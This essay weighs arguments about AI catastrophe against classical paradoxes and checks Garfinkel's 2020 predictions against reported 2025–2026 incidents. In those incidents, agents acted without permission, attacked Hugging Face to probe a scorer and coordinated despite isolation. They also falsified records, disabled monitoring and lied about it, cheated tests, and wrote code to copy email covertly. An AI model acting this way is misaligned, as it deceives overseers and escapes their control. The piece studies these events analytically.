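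Guerzhoy did not claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that it is mathematically impossible, because no model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings. Guerzhoy's diagnosis does not address that argument.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues with making their argument precise enough for a critic to identify its flaw. Arguments about "goals" and "intelligence" are much less precise, so any flaw in them is harder to identify.

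### Garfinkel's comparison with Zeno

Garfinkel had made a similar point in his 2020 interview, when he tried to explain why people who distrusted Bostrom's argument found it hard to say what was wrong with it. He said the argument is about something unfamiliar, the future of AI, and relies on slippery concepts such as intelligence, goals and optimisation power. He compared it with Zeno's argument that motion is impossible, which has only about three steps and is clearly wrong. He said nobody could describe the flaw in Zeno's argument clearly until about 1900, because people lacked concepts such as Cartesian coordinates and infinite sums. (Cauchy had defined infinite sums by 1821, though the work of Cantor and Russell came later.) Garfinkel suggested that if Zeno's argument had been longer and its conclusion not obviously wrong, its flaws could easily have gone unnoticed for a very long time.

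He concluded that simple objections deserve more weight when the opposing argument uses vague concepts. One such objection is that engineers normally solve safety problems as they arise. Another is to ask why anyone would build something so dangerous. He admitted that these can sound very dumb, since anyone can make them.

Garfinkel did not think his objections showed that Bostrom's conclusion was false. He compared himself to someone who reads a mathematical proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, and a better proof may not need the assumption. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident had fallen by roughly a factor of ten, but he still thought people should take the risk extremely seriously and put a lot of resources into finding out how large it is. He also supported the continued growth of AI safety research. He was still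 worried by the more general argument that AI systems already have safety problems, future systems will probably be much more powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

Some defenders of the early arguments replied that the arguments were incomplete rather than mistaken. Bostrom's claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal may well be true, and so may line 2 of his argument. But neither claim establishes which goals developers will give their systems, so the argument needs further premises, which later authors have tried to supply. On this view, the early writers' only mistake was to treat a rough outline as the whole argument.

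Garfinkel accepted part of this reply. He agreed that both claims are correct as people usually state them, and said his complaint was that they fall far short of establishing a high level of risk. But he thought the early arguments also relied on progress becoming sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If that is unlikely, those arguments have a mistaken premise, and adding premises will not fix it. Grace's version would avoid this problem, because it allows AI systems to take control gradually.

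## Where the comparison between AI arguments and classical paradoxes holds and fails

Garfinkel's comparison with Zeno helps explain why critics of arguments about AI find it hard to say what is wrong with those arguments. But it gives the critics much less reason to be confident that the arguments are flawed, because Zeno's critics had grounds for disbelief that nobody has about the future of AI.

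### What nobody has observed

People who saw Diogenes walk across a room could reject Zeno's conclusion that motion is impossible because they had just watched someone move. People can reject the liar's contradiction because most systems of logic rule contradictions out. Neither reason applies to arguments about what happens after people build machines that outperform them at everything, because nobody has seen it happen and logic rules out neither extinction nor prosperity.

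This applies to comforting conclusions as well as frightening ones. The Greeks believed that things move because they had seen them move. The belief that advanced AI will be harmless can also feel like common sense, but people have seen only weaker systems, and they disagree about how much can be learned from them about stronger ones. The claim that human-level AI is impossible also lacks support from observation, since the most anyone could observe is that nobody has built it yet.

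Future observations will affect the three claims differently. A catastrophe would refute the claim that advanced AI is harmless, but too late to help anyone who had relied on that claim. A working human-level machine would refute the claim of impossibility, but further failures to build one would prove as little as the three hundred memoirs sent to the Paris Academy did. The claim that advanced AI will be catastrophic could lose support only gradually, as people used increasingly powerful systems without disaster, because its defenders could reply each time that the dangerous system was still to come.

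### Premises that can gain or lose support

Zeno's premises are mostly about concepts, such as what it takes to complete a series or to be at rest. Nobody could have tested most of them by watching runners more closely, although physicists may one day find that space has a smallest distance. Some premises in arguments about AI are conceptual too, such as the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Others are about what training does to a system and how quickly developers notice their mistakes. Researchers can investigate these, so a reader who cannot find a flaw today may have good evidence about a premise next year.

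The conclusions of AI arguments are also usually about probabilities, which makes partial answers valuable. A reader who gave each of Grace's three lines a probability of 80% had to think a disaster at least 51% likely if people build superhuman AI. If an objection persuades her to lower the second line to 40%, the minimum falls to about 26%. She has not shown that the line is false, but she has halved the support that the argument gives to its conclusion. Garfinkel's tenfold drop in his estimate of the risk was a partial answer of this kind. By contrast, an objection that only halved the probability that motion is impossible would not have helped anyone answer Zeno.

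Lowering the minimum may lower the final estimate by less, because the same outcome can come about in other ways. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the danger that AI systems will pursue goals of their own from the danger of accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a lethal virus. Suppose a reader's estimate of the chance that the first danger will kill everyone drops from 20% to 2%, while her estimate for the second stays at 5%. If the two are independent, she should still put the chance of extinction at almost 7%.

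### What a mistake would cost

If nothing moves, a person who believes that things move loses nothing by being wrong, because she could never have acted differently. But wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a conclusion about AI could do serious harm.

| Conclusion | Cost of wrongly accepting it | Cost of wrongly rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be catastrophic | People give up benefits such as new medicines | People omit precautions that might have saved them |
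| Advanced AI will be harmless | People omit precautions that might have saved them | People pay for precautions that they did not need |
| Human-level AI is impossible | People are unprepared when somebody builds it | People prepare for something that never comes |

Rejecting a conclusion about AI therefore doesn't entitle someone to ignore it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% firmly rejects the claim that the catastrophe will happen, but she should still buy the precaution.

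If the imagined loss is large enough, this reasoning would justify almost any expense on almost any credence above zero, and anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could demand money. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works. Cappelen and colleagues use their doomed climber to argue that some precautions make things worse, so anyone who wants to act on a small credence needs evidence about the precaution as well as the danger.

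### Where flaws can hide

Garfinkel's comparison is more useful as a warning about hidden flaws. Many arguments about AI have more steps than Zeno's and vaguer wording. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, although a disaster that kills thousands is very different from one that kills everybody.

"Loss of control" is another example. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses the phrase for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper's conference that such events were already happening. A careless reader might then reason as follows:

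1. If people lose control of AI, humanity will probably die out.
2. People have already lost control of AI.
3. Therefore, humanity will probably die out.

Line 1 is plausible only if "lose control" means losing it permanently to systems far more capable than people. Line 2 is true only if the phrase includes an incident that lasts a few days. The argument fails in the same way as Buridan's proof that you ate raw meat. However, the change of meaning would be much harder to spot if a hundred pages separated the two lines.

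Optimists can make the same mistake with "safe". Developers have made many systems safe in the sense that they rarely give dangerous answers. It does not follow that developers will make a superhuman system safe in the sense that it never tries to escape their control.

Zeno's conclusion was so plainly false that people looked for his mistake. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe plausible has no such reason to look for a mistake in the argument for it, and someone who finds harmlessness plausible may never notice that they are relying on an argument. A parody, which applies the same reasoning to a case where the conclusion is known to be false, can sometimes help. Guerzhoy showed that van Rooij and colleagues' proof would also rule out programs that already exist. A critic could similarly point out that "Engineers normally solve safety problems as they arise" would have wrongly reassured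 passengers on the *Hindenburg*. Engineers solved that problem only after the crash, when they stopped filling passenger airships with hydrogen. An optimist about AI therefore has to explain why people will still be able to try again after the first serious failure.

### What Garfinkel expected in 2020

One premise in this dispute makes predictions that people can already check. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that if AI progressed gradually, three things would probably happen:

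1. People would notice small failures, including clumsy attempts at deception, before any catastrophic ones.
2. They would learn from these failures by trial and error, and would not go on building systems that kept failing in the same way.
3. They could use AI systems to keep watch on other AI systems.

He put the chance of a very large, sudden jump in ability below 10%, which he called a somewhat made-up number, and said a more sudden jump would weaken all of these expectations. He had few examples besides the robotic gripper, and he knew of no system that had developed the sort of hidden, unintended goals some theorists feared. But he compared AI systems to children, who lie often and get caught often, and thought some would surely be caught among millions of systems.

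### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Developers and outside researchers have since caught many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting without permission or against their users' intentions. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with a model called ROME reported in December 2025 that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open outside connections without permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by inventing results or trying to hide what they had done.

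The most serious publicly known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because of a mistake, many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

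The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records that METR examined. The investigators could not be sure they had seen everything, because they spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week, and missed some of the agents' messages. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation.

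In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker presents this as a growing problem of control in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had interfered with systems for monitoring them during ordinary programming work. The headline of Collins's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (2026) suggests that both agents then lied about it, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* reports a false denial in only one case. OpenAI did not yet know whether the behaviour was accidental or systematic.

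Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

### How well the expectations have held up

Garfinkel's first expectation has held up well so far. People have found many failures and attempts at deception, and none of those described here was a catastrophe. It is harder to tell whether the problem is growing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation quoted by Hindustan Times, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But the count would also rise if people used more agents or reported more of their failures, without any agent behaving worse.

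The known incidents may also be unrepresentative. METR says in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies did not report or did not catch. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi noticed that when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments, it was mostly to announce that they had finished a task. If a model had no reason to announce its escape, people might never find out about it.

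The record supports the second expectation much less. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were already leaving one another notes in May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of the month. In early July OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it, but on 8 July agents found another way to exchange messages through it. Hugging Face was under attack from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July.

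Before the attack, OpenAI had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Indian Express, however, writes that for two months nobody realised what the agents were doing. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. People therefore saw small failures before a larger one, as Garfinkel expected, but did not learn enough from them to prevent it.

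Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a wiki and used it to share tips about cheating in tests. OpenAI did not say when it learned of this, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. The lack of a standard is also a problem for Garfinkel's expectation, because developers can learn from one another's small failures only if they hear about them.

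OpenAI has begun to sound more cautious. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that in September OpenAI doubted whether the industry could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also accepted that it might need to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that its safeguards could keep ahead of the risks. Garfinkel hoped for this sort of restraint, but these statements do not show that developers will hold back when doing so becomes expensive.

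The investigation itself tested the third expectation. AI systems did help people watch other AI systems, but they were easily fooled. Nobody could have read more than a thousand very long records in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis.

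### Why both sides can claim support

Before 2025, a reader could have explained why so few deceptions were known by supposing either that AI systems hardly ever deceived people or that they hid it well. The incidents count against the first explanation and may count against the second. The table shows how the incidents would change a reader's probabilities, using invented starting values.

| Possibility | Before the incidents | Chance of a record like this one | After the incidents |
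|---|---|---|---|
| Training rarely produces deceptive systems | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| It often does, and people notice early | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| It often does, but capable systems hide it until they are strong enough to win | 10% | 30% | 8% |

Her credence that training often produces deceptive systems rises from 40% to 83%, which supports those who fear a catastrophe. But she becomes slightly less worried about systems that hide their aims until it is too late, which supports Garfinkel.

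The second result depends heavily on the 30% in the last row. Perhaps clumsy systems would get caught in any case, and their failures reveal little about what more capable ones would do. If that raises the figure to 90%, her credence in the last possibility rises from 10% to about 21%. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how much the failures of weak systems reveal about strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares had disputed with their critics before the incidents.

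Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives a reason to choose a higher figure. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have hidden if they had tried. She calls the attack a major warning and doubts that people will get another as clear before it is too late. She also considers it far more severe than the publicly known cases of six months earlier. If she is right about the size of that change, progress may be less gradual than Garfinkel's expectations require.

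Her essay also contains evidence that complicates the case for catastrophe. Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, but Cotra saw agents risk failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and several volunteers ended their runs early. Bostrom's defenders can reasonably answer that an agent whose goal is to help the group has reason to sacrifice itself, and that the group kept acquiring information and access. But then whether a single agent protects itself is a poor test of Bostrom's premise.

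The incidents have less bearing on whether human-level AI is possible. Agents that divided a research project among hundreds of participants are hard to dismiss as mere imitations, but they were working on computer security, where a program can check many of the results. Someone who thinks no machine could match people at everything can still accept all of METR's findings.

### Forecasters without a shared certainty

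AI experts still disagree about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote in reply to a colleague's resignation that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Hindustan Times also quotes his view that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She said this two years before the attack on Hugging Face, so part of the disagreement may come from newer evidence. But she also said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and the incidents do not directly test that belief.

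The two forecasts show that experts do not share a certainty about AI like the Greeks' certainty that things move, though they don't show how opinion is distributed. Someone who is sure that AI will be catastrophic, or sure that it won't, therefore cannot assume that any sensible observer would agree. They may have good reasons, but unlike Diogenes, they need to state them and let others examine them.

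More precise forecasts would help only if people could check them. Cotra expects that by early 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, where they would keep running without the company's knowledge. Finding one would prove her right, but finding none would not show whether agents were incapable of it, capable but not inclined to try, or already running somewhere nobody had looked.
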